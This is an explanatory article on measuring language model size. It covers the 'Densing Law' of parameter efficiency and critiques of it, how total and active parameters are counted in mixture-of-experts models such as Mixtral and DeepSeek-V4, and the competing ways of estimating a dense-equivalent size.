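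"Densing Law of LLMs" defines a model's density as the number of parameters a model from a reference series would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. The paper estimates density for 29 open-weight pretrained models released from Llama 1 onwards, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Llama 1 had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. Llama 3.1 405B was among the strongest open-weight models of its time but not among the densest.

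The law describes the highest density achieved by a given date, rather than the average. With t in days, the fitted line is

ln(highest density) = 0.0073 × t + constant

The highest density doubles every ln 2 / 0.0073 = 95 days, or a little over three months. On MMLU alone, where the data go back to GPT-3, the doubling time was about 144 days before the release of ChatGPT. A later version of the study covered 51 models released up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

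Suppose the densest model available today has 70 billion parameters. If the law holds, a model with 35 billion will match it in 95 days and one with 17.5 billion in 190 days. After a year, the size needed will have halved 3.8 times, to about 5 billion. With the later estimate of 3.5 months per halving, it would be about 6.5 billion.

Xiao and colleagues compare Mistral-7B, released in September 2023, with MiniCPM-2.4B, which matched it 127 days later with about 35% as many parameters. The law predicts 40% after that interval, so MiniCPM needed slightly fewer parameters than predicted. The researchers' own team developed MiniCPM.

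Xiao and colleagues also compared several small models with the larger ones they were derived from, either by distillation or by pruning, which removes the less useful parts of a network. Surprisingly, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its parent. The Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters were less dense than Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma-2-2B was less dense than Gemma-2-27B. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the developers had not trained the small models for long enough. Distillation can improve a small model and still leave it with less ability per parameter than its teacher.

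### Objections to the law

Benjamin and Lawrence examined the law while checking later research on model size, and they call it suspicious. They object to the study's tiny in-house reference models, its failure to control for several factors, and its statistics, but they have not published a detailed analysis.

The reference models are a weakness because the largest has only 828 million parameters and was trained on about 50 billion tokens. The researchers extended its curve to one trillion tokens, 20 times as many, and used it to rate models of up to 405 billion parameters. They checked that their S-shaped curve predicted the scores of two models left out of the fit, each with tens of billions of parameters. This supports the step from loss to score, but not the step from size to loss, where most of the extrapolation happens.

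If the curve overstated every effective size by the same factor, every density would be too high, but the doubling time would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank as models improved. There is some reason to suspect an error, because MiniCPM-3-4B has a density of about 3 even though it was trained on the same collection of text as the reference models. Longer training or other changes to the training recipe may also explain the gap. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models.

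The researchers also acknowledge contamination, which occurs when test questions, or material much like them, get into the training text. They rated only pretrained models, partly to avoid post-training data that resembles the tests, but many developers now mix such data into pretraining. This could distort the trend. In Meta's experiment with practice questions, the 8B model gained a lot and the 405B model almost nothing, which suggests that contamination would make a small model look much denser than it is. The researchers propose using newly written tests in future.

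Another objection is that developers have been training each small model with more and more compute, which density doesn't reflect because it divides by parameters alone. Benjamin and Lawrence ask whether this could explain the whole law. Xiao and colleagues themselves attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data, and contrast Llama 1's 1.4 trillion tokens with Llama 3's 15 trillion.

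The corrected scaling formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of longer training. It predicts that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion. The smaller model would therefore have a density of 2.9 relative to a one-trillion-token reference, even with no improvement in technique or text quality. The reported rise in density, from below 0.1 to about 3, is more than thirtyfold, so longer training could account for a good part of it but probably not for most. The rest must come from better text, better methods, contamination or measurement errors, and the study provides no way to separate their contributions.

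Dividing ability by parameter count is also becoming less natural, because two models of equal size can differ greatly in how many tokens they write before answering, and so in how much computation they use. Xiao and colleagues propose that future versions of the law compare computation per answer instead.

It is unclear whether density has kept rising at the same rate since April 2025. AIMultiple, an analyst website, tracked 99 models up to October 2026 and found that its index of "intelligence density" rose 4.6-fold in 2025 and about twofold in 2026. However, this index does not measure the same thing as density, because it divides test scores by active parameters, training compute and price, and AIMultiple switched to harder tests in 2025.

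### Size within one family

When the recipe and date are fixed, larger models still usually do better. Llama 2 is a good test because Meta trained all four sizes on the same 2 trillion tokens. Touvron and colleagues reported these scores before post-training:

| Llama 2 model | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 45.3% | 32.6% | 16.8% | 14.6% |
| 13B | 54.8% | 39.4% | 24.5% | 28.7% |
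| 34B | 62.6% | 44.1% | 27.8% | 24.2% |
| 70B | 68.9% | 51.2% | 37.5% | 35.2% |

The only exception is in mathematics, where the 34B model did worse than the 13B.

The pattern held when models were trained for much longer. On all nine tests Meta lists for the post-trained Llama 3.1 models of July 2024, the 70B model beats the 8B and the 405B beats the 70B. The second increase in size brought smaller gains than the first. From 8 to 70 billion parameters, MMLU rose from 73.0% to 86.0% and MATH from 51.9% to 68.0%. From 70 to 405 billion, they rose only to 88.6% and 73.8%. MMLU leaves little room for improvement at that level, but GPQA Diamond leaves plenty, and scores on it rose from 31.8% to 48.0% and then only to 49.0%.

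Size is a much less useful guide when comparing models from different generations, though it remains more useful for some abilities than for others. After post-training, Llama 3 8B beats Llama 2 70B by 62.2% to 25.6% on HumanEval and by 30.0% to 11.6% on MATH. But on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the pretrained Llama 3 8B scores 78.5% by Meta's figures, below both Llama 2 70B (87.5%) and Llama 2 13B (79.6%), even though it was trained on over seven times as much text as either. This fits the finding in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) that recall of obscure facts at a given size has not improved over time.

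## How are the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model counted?

The Llama models compared above are dense, so one number describes the size of each. The largest open-weight models of 2026 are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which have both a total and an active parameter count, and the total can be 30 times the active count. The parameters of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, are easy to count by hand because *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) lists the model's dimensions.

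### One layer, step by step

Mixtral has 32 layers. Each has the usual attention block, which processes every token, but eight feed-forward blocks instead of one. These are the experts, and each has its own parameters. A token's list of 4,096 numbers arrives from the attention block and goes through four steps:

- The router, a small matrix of 4,096 × 8 parameters, turns the list into eight scores, one for each expert.
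- The router keeps the two highest scores and drops the other six.
- A function called softmax turns the two scores into shares that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, become shares of 0.73 and 0.27.
- The two chosen experts each process the list. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its share and adds the results.

With x for the token's list, W for the router's matrix and Eᵢ for expert i, the output y is

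y = Σ Softmax(Top2(x · W))ᵢ × Eᵢ(x)

Six of the eight shares are zero, so the computer can skip those experts. The next token may go to a different pair. Each of the 32 layers has its own router and its own eight experts, so this selection happens 32 times per token.

Jiang and colleagues found little sign that experts specialize by subject, despite the name. The router sent biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific papers full of formulas to much the same experts. Syntax mattered more. For instance, the router often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert.

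A router can send most tokens to a few experts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek counters this during training by adjusting a small correction to each expert's score according to how many tokens that expert has been receiving. Many newer models also have a shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts the router chooses. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* that models with shared experts did significantly better than models without them.

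### Counting Mixtral

Each of Mixtral's experts has three matrices, one more than GPT-3's feed-forward blocks, because Mixtral uses a newer design, SwiGLU. Each matrix has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, so each expert has 176.2 million parameters. The attention block has two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and two smaller ones of 4,096 × 1,024 for the keys and values, for a total of 41.9 million parameters per layer. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, with separate embedding tables for input and output.

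| Part | Stored | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 32 × 8 × 176.2 million = 45.10 billion | 32 × 2 × 176.2 million = 11.27 billion |
| Attention | 32 × 41.9 million = 1.34 billion | 1.34 billion |
| Embeddings | 2 × 32,000 × 4,096 = 0.26 billion | 0.26 billion |
| Routers | 0.001 billion | 0.001 billion |
| Sum | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion |

Jiang and colleagues round these figures to 47 and 13 billion. The active figure includes the whole input embedding table, although a token uses only one row of it. Without the table, the active figure would be 12.7 billion.

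Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters, not the 8 × 7 = 56 billion its name suggests. *Aurora* (2023), a paper on training Mixtral to chat in Chinese, mistakenly described the model as eight experts with 7 billion parameters each. Mistral 7B is a dense model with the same design as Mixtral but only one feed-forward block per layer. It has 5.64 billion parameters in those blocks and 1.60 billion in attention and embeddings. Mixtral has eight times as many feed-forward parameters but the same number in attention and embeddings, so its total is 8 × 5.64 + 1.60 = 46.7 billion. Its active count includes the feed-forward parameters for two experts, which makes it 2 × 5.64 + 1.60 = 12.9 billion, not 14 billion.

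An estimate of active parameters can also be too low if it leaves out the parts that every token uses. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said the model had 2.8 trillion parameters in total and used 16 of 896 experts for each token. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article published before the model could be downloaded, estimated 50 billion active parameters. That is exactly 2.8 trillion × 16/896, which would be right if the model consisted entirely of those experts. The actual figure, given on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, is 104 billion. More than half of the active parameters are therefore in parts that every token uses, such as attention and two shared experts.

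### Memory and arithmetic

The total count determines how much memory a model needs, because the next token may go to any expert. At 16 bits per parameter, Mixtral takes up 93 gigabytes, compared with 26 gigabytes for a dense model of 13 billion parameters. Moonshot distributes Kimi K3 at about 4 bits per parameter, and the model still needs about 1.4 terabytes.

The number of active parameters determines most of the computation per token. At two operations per active parameter, Mixtral performs about 26 billion operations per token, while a dense model with the same total number of parameters would perform about 93 billion.

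Training compute also depends on the active count, so that is the N to use in C ≈ 6ND. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model, even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about four times as many total parameters. Using the total count instead would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 33 times too high.

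In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated the operations per token directly, including the attention comparisons that the formula omits, and used the result as a third measure of size. Three of their designs needed almost the same number of operations per token, but their total parameter counts ranged from 5.3 to 10.0 billion.

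### Why a busy server reads most of the experts

The number of active parameters is a poor guide to the cost of running a model for many users at once. A server handles users in batches, producing one new token for each user in the batch at every step. To do this, the processor has to fetch the parameters it needs from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic unless the batch is very large. It fetches only the active parameters when there is a single user, but with many users it has to fetch every expert needed for any of their tokens.

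*SlimWise* (2026) gives a formula for the expected number of different experts that one layer needs. If the layer has m experts, each token uses k of them at random, and there are B tokens in the batch, the number is

m × [1 − (1 − k/m)^B]

For two of the models above, the formula gives these shares of the experts:

| Tokens in the batch | Mixtral (2 of 8 experts) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (6 of 384 experts) |
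|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 90% | 12% |
| 64 | 100% | 64% |
| 256 | 100% | 98% |

The share of expert parameters used rises with batch size, though more slowly because real routers favour some experts over others. In *SlimWise*'s measurements, a batch of 64 tokens used about 75% of the expert parameters, and the largest batch used nearly all of them. *XShare* (2026) reports 62% for a batch of 32 and 95% for a batch of 64. The slower rise matters to users because, at moderate batch sizes, the time per step grows roughly in line with the number of different experts used, according to *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025).

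A dense model fetches all its parameters at every step but uses each one for the whole batch. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the router makes 384 expert choices per layer for a batch of 64 tokens. These are spread over about 244 different experts, so the processor uses each expert it fetches for only 1.6 tokens on average. Serving this model at that batch size therefore costs considerably more than serving a dense model with 49 billion parameters. The gap narrows in very large batches, where many tokens share each expert and arithmetic accounts for most of the cost.

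### How sparse the models have become

Developers call an MoE model sparser when it uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token. The table shows how much sparser MoE models have become since Mixtral. The figures for the DeepSeek models come from *DeepSeek-V4*. Those for A.X K2, a model built for a South Korean government project, come from its developers' *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Those for Mistral Large 4 come from Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026).

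| Model | Year | Total | Active | Active share | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 27 |
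| A.X K2 | 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 21 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% | 20 |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the same 2.8 trillion parameters for the latest Kimi model, a post-trained version of K3 that the company announced on Kimi's blog in October 2026.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores six times as many parameters as Mixtral but does about the same arithmetic per token. Extra experts add to the total parameter count but not to the active count, as long as each token still uses the same number of experts. A.X K2 has 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor. Based on the model's published dimensions, this increase added about 170 billion parameters, while the active count stayed at 33 billion.

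Zhao and colleagues trained 446 models to find out how sparse an MoE model should be. In their fit, the share of active parameters that gives the lowest loss falls from 43% for a model with 20 billion parameters to 20% for one with a trillion. Once they took cost into account, the best share was between 5% and 9%. Most of the 2026 models are slightly sparser than that. The largest model in the study had only 9 billion parameters, so applying its results to a trillion-parameter model is a long extrapolation, and the developers may have better evidence from their own tests.

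Making the experts sparser saves less and less arithmetic, because every token still goes through the attention blocks. Experts account for 11.3 billion of Mixtral's 12.9 billion active parameters, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's dimensions imply that they account for only about 28 billion of its 49 billion.

### Which number gets quoted

Some models no longer have a single total or active parameter count. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram, a set of tables in which the model looks up entries based on the tokens in the text. It uses 8 billion parameters per token to read a prompt and 16 billion to write an answer, because most of the prompt skips the upper half of the layers. The ratio of total to active parameters ranges from 35 to 94, depending on which counts are used. DeepSeek describes the model as having a third of V4-Pro's total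 parameters and a quarter of its active ones. The total in that comparison excludes Engram, which would raise the share to almost half, and the active count matches the average of 8 and 16 billion rather than either figure.

A model's total parameter count can also change between versions. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters in preview and 1.7 trillion at full release. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page, the full release has an extra module that drafts tokens ahead of the main model. This module may explain the difference.

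Headlines usually give the total parameter count. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* rounds 2.8 trillion up to 3 trillion, and the model's total is 27 times its active count. Franzen's headline gives Mistral Large 4 a trillion parameters, as does Stanciuc's (2026) *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Franzen's article adds that 49 billion are active, so using the headline figure to estimate the arithmetic per token would overstate it by a factor of about 20.

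The active count can also mislead, because it doesn't reflect how much memory a model needs. Jiang and colleagues' main results table lists Mixtral as a 13-billion-parameter model next to Llama 2 70B, and they correctly stress that it uses five times fewer active parameters. But Mixtral needs only a third less memory, as they acknowledge in the text. A quoted size for any MoE model, including the rumoured sizes of GPT-4, is hard to interpret without knowing which count it is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is four times as large as Llama 3 405B by total parameters and an eighth as large by active parameters, and neither count is enough to determine which dense model it matches in ability.

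## What size of dense model is a mixture-of-experts model worth?

The dense-equivalent size of an MoE model is the size of the dense model that would match it on a stated measure, such as loss, a test score or running cost. If one conversion worked for every measure, people could place MoE and dense models on a single scale. Depending on the conversion, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could fall anywhere from 49 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters on that scale.

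### Mixtral and Llama 2 70B

The best-known comparison comes from Mistral. Jiang and colleagues ran the same tests on Mixtral 8x7B, Meta's Llama 2 70B and Mistral's own dense 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.6% | 69.9% | 62.5% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.5% | 73.0% | 62.5% |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 30.6% | 25.4% | 23.2% |
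| HellaSwag (common sense) | 84.4% | 85.4% | 81.0% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 77.2% | 80.4% | 74.2% |
| HumanEval (code) | 40.2% | 29.3% | 26.2% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 74.4% | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| MATH | 28.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% |

Mixtral won five of these eight tests while using less than a fifth as many parameters per token as Llama 2 70B. People often summarize this as 70B quality with the compute of a 13B model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly answers a study question by describing Mixtral as matching Llama 2 70B "at 13B compute cost".

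The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts, because the two companies trained on different text. Meta used 2 trillion tokens. Mistral has not published how much text it used or where the text came from.

Mistral 7B gives some idea of how much this matters. It has no experts, yet its MMLU score is only 0.1 points below the 62.6% that Meta reported for Llama 2 34B, a model almost five times as large. If Mistral's training gave the same proportional advantage at larger sizes, a dense Mistral model of about 15 billion parameters would have matched Llama 2 70B on MMLU, and Mixtral's dense-equivalent size would be about 15 billion, not 70 billion. On TriviaQA, Mistral 7B was only about as good as Llama 2 13B, which scored 64.0%, and the same calculation gives almost 40 billion. Both estimates are rough, since Mixtral's training text may also have differed from Mistral 7B's.

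### The square-root rule

A popular shortcut takes the geometric mean of the two parameter counts:

dense-equivalent size ≈ √(total × active)

For Mixtral, this gives √(46.7 × 12.9), or 24.5 billion. It gives 158 billion for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, and 280 billion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The earliest traceable source for the geometric mean rule is a talk at Stanford by Albert Jiang, first author of the Mixtral paper. Recall's *Demystifying Mixtral of Experts* (2024), an automated summary of the talk, lists the geometric mean as a good rule of thumb for a model's capability, but adds that it depends on training quality and token efficiency. The summary garbles several names and contains no data or derivation for the rule.

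The rule spread anyway, mostly without the caveats. coder543, a commenter on Hacker News, called it years old and no longer relevant, "despite how frequently it is quoted on Reddit". *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a variant that counts a model's shared parameters in full and multiplies the expert parameters by √(k/E), where k is the number of experts used per token and E the number available. For Mixtral, this gives 1.6 + 45.1 × √(2/8), or 24.2 billion parameters. The paper justifies the variant only by the intuition that a model's capacity lies between its active and total counts.

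Many other formulas would also give an answer between the total and active parameter counts. The square-root rule has no term for the amount of training text or the task. Under this rule, doubling the total count while holding the active count fixed always raises the equivalent dense size by 41%, even if the developer has too little text to train the new experts.

The result can also depend on whether the counts include embeddings. The smallest models in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) have 9.7 million active parameters, nearly all of them embeddings, and the sparsest of these models has 15.0 million in total. Its dense equivalent under the rule is 1.2 times its active count. Without embeddings, it has 0.11 million active and 5.3 million total parameters, and the multiple is 6.9. Including or excluding embeddings hardly matters for very large models, but it makes the rule hard to test on small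 ones.

### Early scaling laws for MoE models

A better way to find dense-equivalent sizes is to train dense and MoE models on the same text and fit a scaling law to the results. Clark and colleagues at DeepMind were among the first to do this, in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022). They started from dense models of different sizes, varied the number of experts and trained every model on 130 billion tokens. With N for the size of the starting model, E for the number of experts and a, b, c and d for fitted constants, their law is

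L(N, E) = (10^(d/a) / N)^a × (1/E)^(b + c log N)

A dense model has E = 1, which makes the last factor 1. Setting the two losses equal gives

dense-equivalent size = N × E^((b + c log N)/a)

Clark and colleagues fitted a scaling law in which the exponent on the number of experts shrinks as the base model grows, so extra experts help a large model less than a small one. The law implied that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models at around a trillion parameters. They also found diminishing returns from adding experts to a model of a given size.

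Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, attributed that prediction to training every model on the same 130 billion tokens. A trillion-parameter model would be badly undertrained on so little text, and undertraining hurts MoE models more than dense ones. They trained over 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens. Each MoE model's expert layers had 64 times as many parameters as the corresponding layers of a dense model.

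They also varied the granularity G, which is the number of small experts that replace one full-sized expert. At G = 8, each expert is an eighth of the usual size and each token uses eight times as many of them, so the active count stays the same but the router has more combinations to choose from. With N now standing for total parameters without embeddings, the fitted law is

L(N, D, G) = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58) / N^0.115 + 30.8 / D^0.147

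Raising G from 1 to 16 reduces the size penalty by about 8%. Making the experts smaller eventually stops helping, because the router has to score all of them for every token.

By this law, an MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and the factor passes 40 at 10²⁵ FLOP. These multiples are large partly because loss falls slowly with compute. In the same study's dense fit, cutting the reducible part of the loss by 10% takes about five times the compute, so a modest error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the multiple.

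### One model at two training lengths

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted one law to both kinds of model, which makes it possible to calculate a dense-equivalent size directly. They trained more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. The models had between 1 and 32 experts per layer, and each token used one expert. For any fixed number of experts, their law reduces to DeepMind's form, with N as the active count:

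L(N, D) = m/N^μ + n/D^ν + 1.3637

| | m | μ | n | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 30.36 | 0.1817 | 53.98 | 0.1965 |
| 8 experts | 21.83 | 0.1676 | 119.91 | 0.2338 |

One of their 8-expert models has 469 million active and 2.1 billion total parameters, and they trained it for several lengths between 1 and 32 billion tokens. Its dense-equivalent size takes three steps to find:

- Put 469 million and the number of tokens into the 8-expert formula to get the loss.
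- Subtract 1.3637 and the dense formula's data penalty for the same number of tokens. What remains is the size penalty that a dense model would need.
- Solve 30.36/N^0.1817 for the N that gives this penalty.

| Training tokens | Loss of the MoE model | Dense data penalty | Size penalty left over | Dense-equivalent size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.076 | 0.920 | 0.792 | 0.52 billion |
| 32 billion | 2.552 | 0.466 | 0.723 | 0.86 billion |

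When trained on 1 billion tokens, the MoE model matches a dense model with 11% more parameters than its own active count. With 32 billion tokens, the figure rises to 83%. The formula's typical error of about 0.006 in loss would move either estimate by around 5%, far less than the difference between them. The figure is probably lower with less text because the router spreads the text over eight experts. Each expert learns from about an eighth of the tokens, which isn't enough when there is little text.

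The square-root rule equates this model to a dense model of 1.0 billion parameters at any training length. The formula's estimate peaks at about 0.9 billion, even when extended far past the tested range.

Researchers disagree about whether the amount of training text matters in this way. In *Toward Inference-optimal Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models*, Yun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared dense models with models that had 4 to 32 experts, and saw the same benefit from extra experts at every training length between 2.5 and 20 billion tokens. Over that range, the formula above raises the equivalent dense size from 0.64 to 0.84 billion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues' results are closer to the formula, because in their fit more text reduces loss faster for MoE models than for dense ones.

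The joint law also implies much smaller compute savings than the 20-fold figure. At 10²⁰ FLOP, its coefficients give savings of about 1.7-fold for 8 experts and 2.9-fold for 32. The earlier study used more experts and made them smaller, which should increase the savings, but probably not enough to explain a gap this large.

### Larger and sparser models

In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group turned the compute multiple into a standard measure called efficiency leverage. It is the training compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the MoE model needs. They trained over 300 models to find what determines it. The share of active parameters and the compute budget mattered most, and leverage grew as that share fell and the budget rose.

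They then tested the result with a larger pair of models, both trained on the same trillion tokens. An MoE model with 0.85 billion active parameters matched a dense one with 6.1 billion, so its dense-equivalent size was about seven times its active count. It had roughly 17 billion parameters in total, so the square-root rule gives a dense-equivalent size of just under 4 billion. The rule's estimate was too high for the small model trained on 32 billion tokens and too low for this one.

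At Tencent, Zhao and colleagues used their 446 experiments to fit a law with separate terms for total parameters N and active parameters Nₐ. G here stands for the number of experts each token uses, and S for the share of them that process every token:

L = (eG + f/G + mS² + nS) × (1/N^α + k/Nₐ^α + hNₐ/N) + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/Nₐ^α + ε

The other letters are fitted constants. This law had an average error of 0.006 in loss, compared with 0.015 and 0.018 for two earlier MoE laws refitted to the same data.

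Tencent's law conflicts with the square-root rule, under which a model with a tenth of the active parameters can make up for it with ten times the total. In Tencent's law, a low active count has its own penalty, c/Nₐ^α, which adding experts doesn't remove. The term hNₐ/N works in the other direction, because at a fixed total, a higher active count means fewer and larger experts, and past some point that makes the model worse. Like Yun and colleagues' law, Tencent's adds the data penalty separately, so the value of extra experts doesn't depend on the amount of training text.

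*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) puts more weight on the active count. It derives worst-case limits on error for a simplified class of MoE models. With enough experts, these limits improve with active parameters at the same rate as a dense model's limits improve with total parameters, though having more experts to choose from adds a small penalty. Real models may do better than the worst case if their experts specialise.

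Wan and colleagues trained over 670 MoE models with 12 to 30 times as many total parameters as active ones, close to the ratios of 2026's largest models. They found that as compute grows, a wider range of designs comes close to the best loss. Two large models can therefore have quite different parameter counts and almost the same loss.

Most of these laws are based on small models, and some on models much less sparse than today's. The sparsest model in Ludziejewski and colleagues' study used 6.4% of its parameters per token, about twice the share used by the sparsest 2026 models in Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) concludes that good MoE designs give better quality for the same compute, but that any particular MoE model may still perform worse than a dense one.

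### Equal memory

MoE models are often considered wasteful of memory because they must store every expert. A dense model with the same total parameters and the same training text would probably perform better, because it uses all its parameters for every token. But the MoE model needs less compute per token, so it can be trained on more text with the same compute budget.

Ludziejewski and colleagues tested this trade with a dense model, a two-expert model and a four-expert model, each with 1.1 billion total parameters. The compute needed to train the dense model on 12 billion tokens could train the two-expert model on 18.7 billion or the four-expert model on 31 billion. Over a range of compute budgets, the MoE models reached a lower loss than the dense model, even where the dense model had trained past its optimal length. When running, the two-expert model also needs 36% less computation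 per token than the dense model, and the four-expert model needs 61% less.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) also finds that MoE models can beat dense models with the same total parameter count and the same compute. Both results depend on having enough new text, because MoE models overfit to repeated text more than dense models do (*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, 2026).

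The best choice therefore depends on the size of the training budget relative to the memory. Ludziejewski and colleagues used their law to calculate the best number of experts for three common amounts of memory: those of a gaming graphics card, one data-centre processor and a server with eight such processors.

| Training compute | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
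| 10²² FLOP | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ FLOP | dense | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | dense | dense | 16 |

When training compute is plentiful and memory is limited, even a dense model can train on so much text that more would add little, so it is better to use every stored parameter. The lower rows are long extrapolations, since 10²⁴ FLOP is nearly 2,000 times the compute of the study's largest runs. Still, they suggest a reason to choose a dense design for a small model meant to run on a single graphics card.

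### Knowledge and reasoning

All of these laws predict loss, which averages over everything in a text, but extra experts don't improve every ability equally. A model needs only a small part of its knowledge for any one token, so an expert can store facts that most tokens never use. More experts therefore make room for more facts with almost no extra computation. They help less with reasoning within a single prediction, because the model has to combine several pieces of information in one pass through its layers, and only the active parameters take part.

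Jelassi and colleagues tested this idea in *Mixture of Parrots* (2025) by adding experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed. Memorisation kept improving, but reasoning levelled off. They also proved that MoE models below a certain width can't solve some problems about graphs (networks of points and links), however many experts they have, while a slightly wider dense model can. In models trained on ordinary text, extra experts helped more on tests of knowledge than on tests of reasoning.

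Later work has found similar results. Abnar and colleagues' *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) mainly studies how sparse a model should be, and finds that the answer depends on the limits on total size and training compute. It also finds that, among models with the same loss, denser ones do better at reading comprehension, where the model must work with a passage it is given. Li found that total parameters predict the recall of facts better than active parameters do.

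Mixtral's scores don't show this pattern. It scored 24 points higher than Mistral 7B on GSM8K's word problems but only 9 points higher on TriviaQA. According to Recall's summary, Jiang speculated that the gain in reasoning might come from greater knowledge or from tests that define reasoning loosely. Different training text could also explain it. Jelassi and colleagues' experiments are better evidence because they changed the number of experts while keeping the active parameter count fixed.

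An MoE model can have different dense-equivalent sizes for different tasks. Its dense-equivalent size should be closer to its total parameter count for remembering facts, and closer to its active parameter count for reasoning in a single step.

### Choosing a comparison

There is no single exchange rate between MoE and dense parameters. For Mixtral 8x7B alone, the methods in this section and the serving-cost formula below give answers that differ by a factor of more than three:

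| What the dense model has to match | Dense-equivalent size of Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|
| Computation per token | 12.9 billion |
| MMLU score, adjusted for Mistral's training | about 15 billion |
| Square-root rule (no stated measure) | 24.5 billion |
| Cost of writing short answers quickly | about 29 billion |
| TriviaQA score, adjusted for Mistral's training | almost 40 billion |
| Memory for parameters | 46.7 billion |

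Equal training compute is the right basis for judging whether a design uses a developer's budget better, and for measuring progress in training methods. Efficiency leverage is a good way to state the result if both models train on the same text and the budget is given with the figure.

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware should compare models that take up equal memory. For Mixtral, that means dense models of about 47 billion parameters, not 13 billion. For models stored at different precisions, gigabytes are a better measure than parameters.

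A company that serves many users cares most about cost per token, which depends on how it runs the model. Epoch AI estimated dense-equivalent sizes for this purpose. Arithmetic is the main cost of reading a prompt, so the active count is the right one to use there. Writing quickly requires small batches, for which memory and communication between processors matter more. For short texts in that case, Epoch AI's estimate is

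dense-equivalent size = total × (experts used per token)^0.63 / (number of experts)^0.44

This gives the 29 billion parameters in the table for Mixtral 8x7B and about 90 billion for Mixtral 8x22B, which has 140 billion in total. With long texts, attention uses most of the resources needed to run the model, and no simple conversion works.

The cheapest design to serve may not be the cheapest to train. Yun and colleagues found that models with 4 or 8 experts gave the best quality for a given serving cost, but needed 2.4 to 4.3 times as much training compute to reach the same quality as models with more experts. With a fixed training budget, a smaller 8- or 16-expert model trained on more text matched the best 4-expert model at about half the serving cost.

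## Where do the reported sizes of GPT-4 and later closed models come from?

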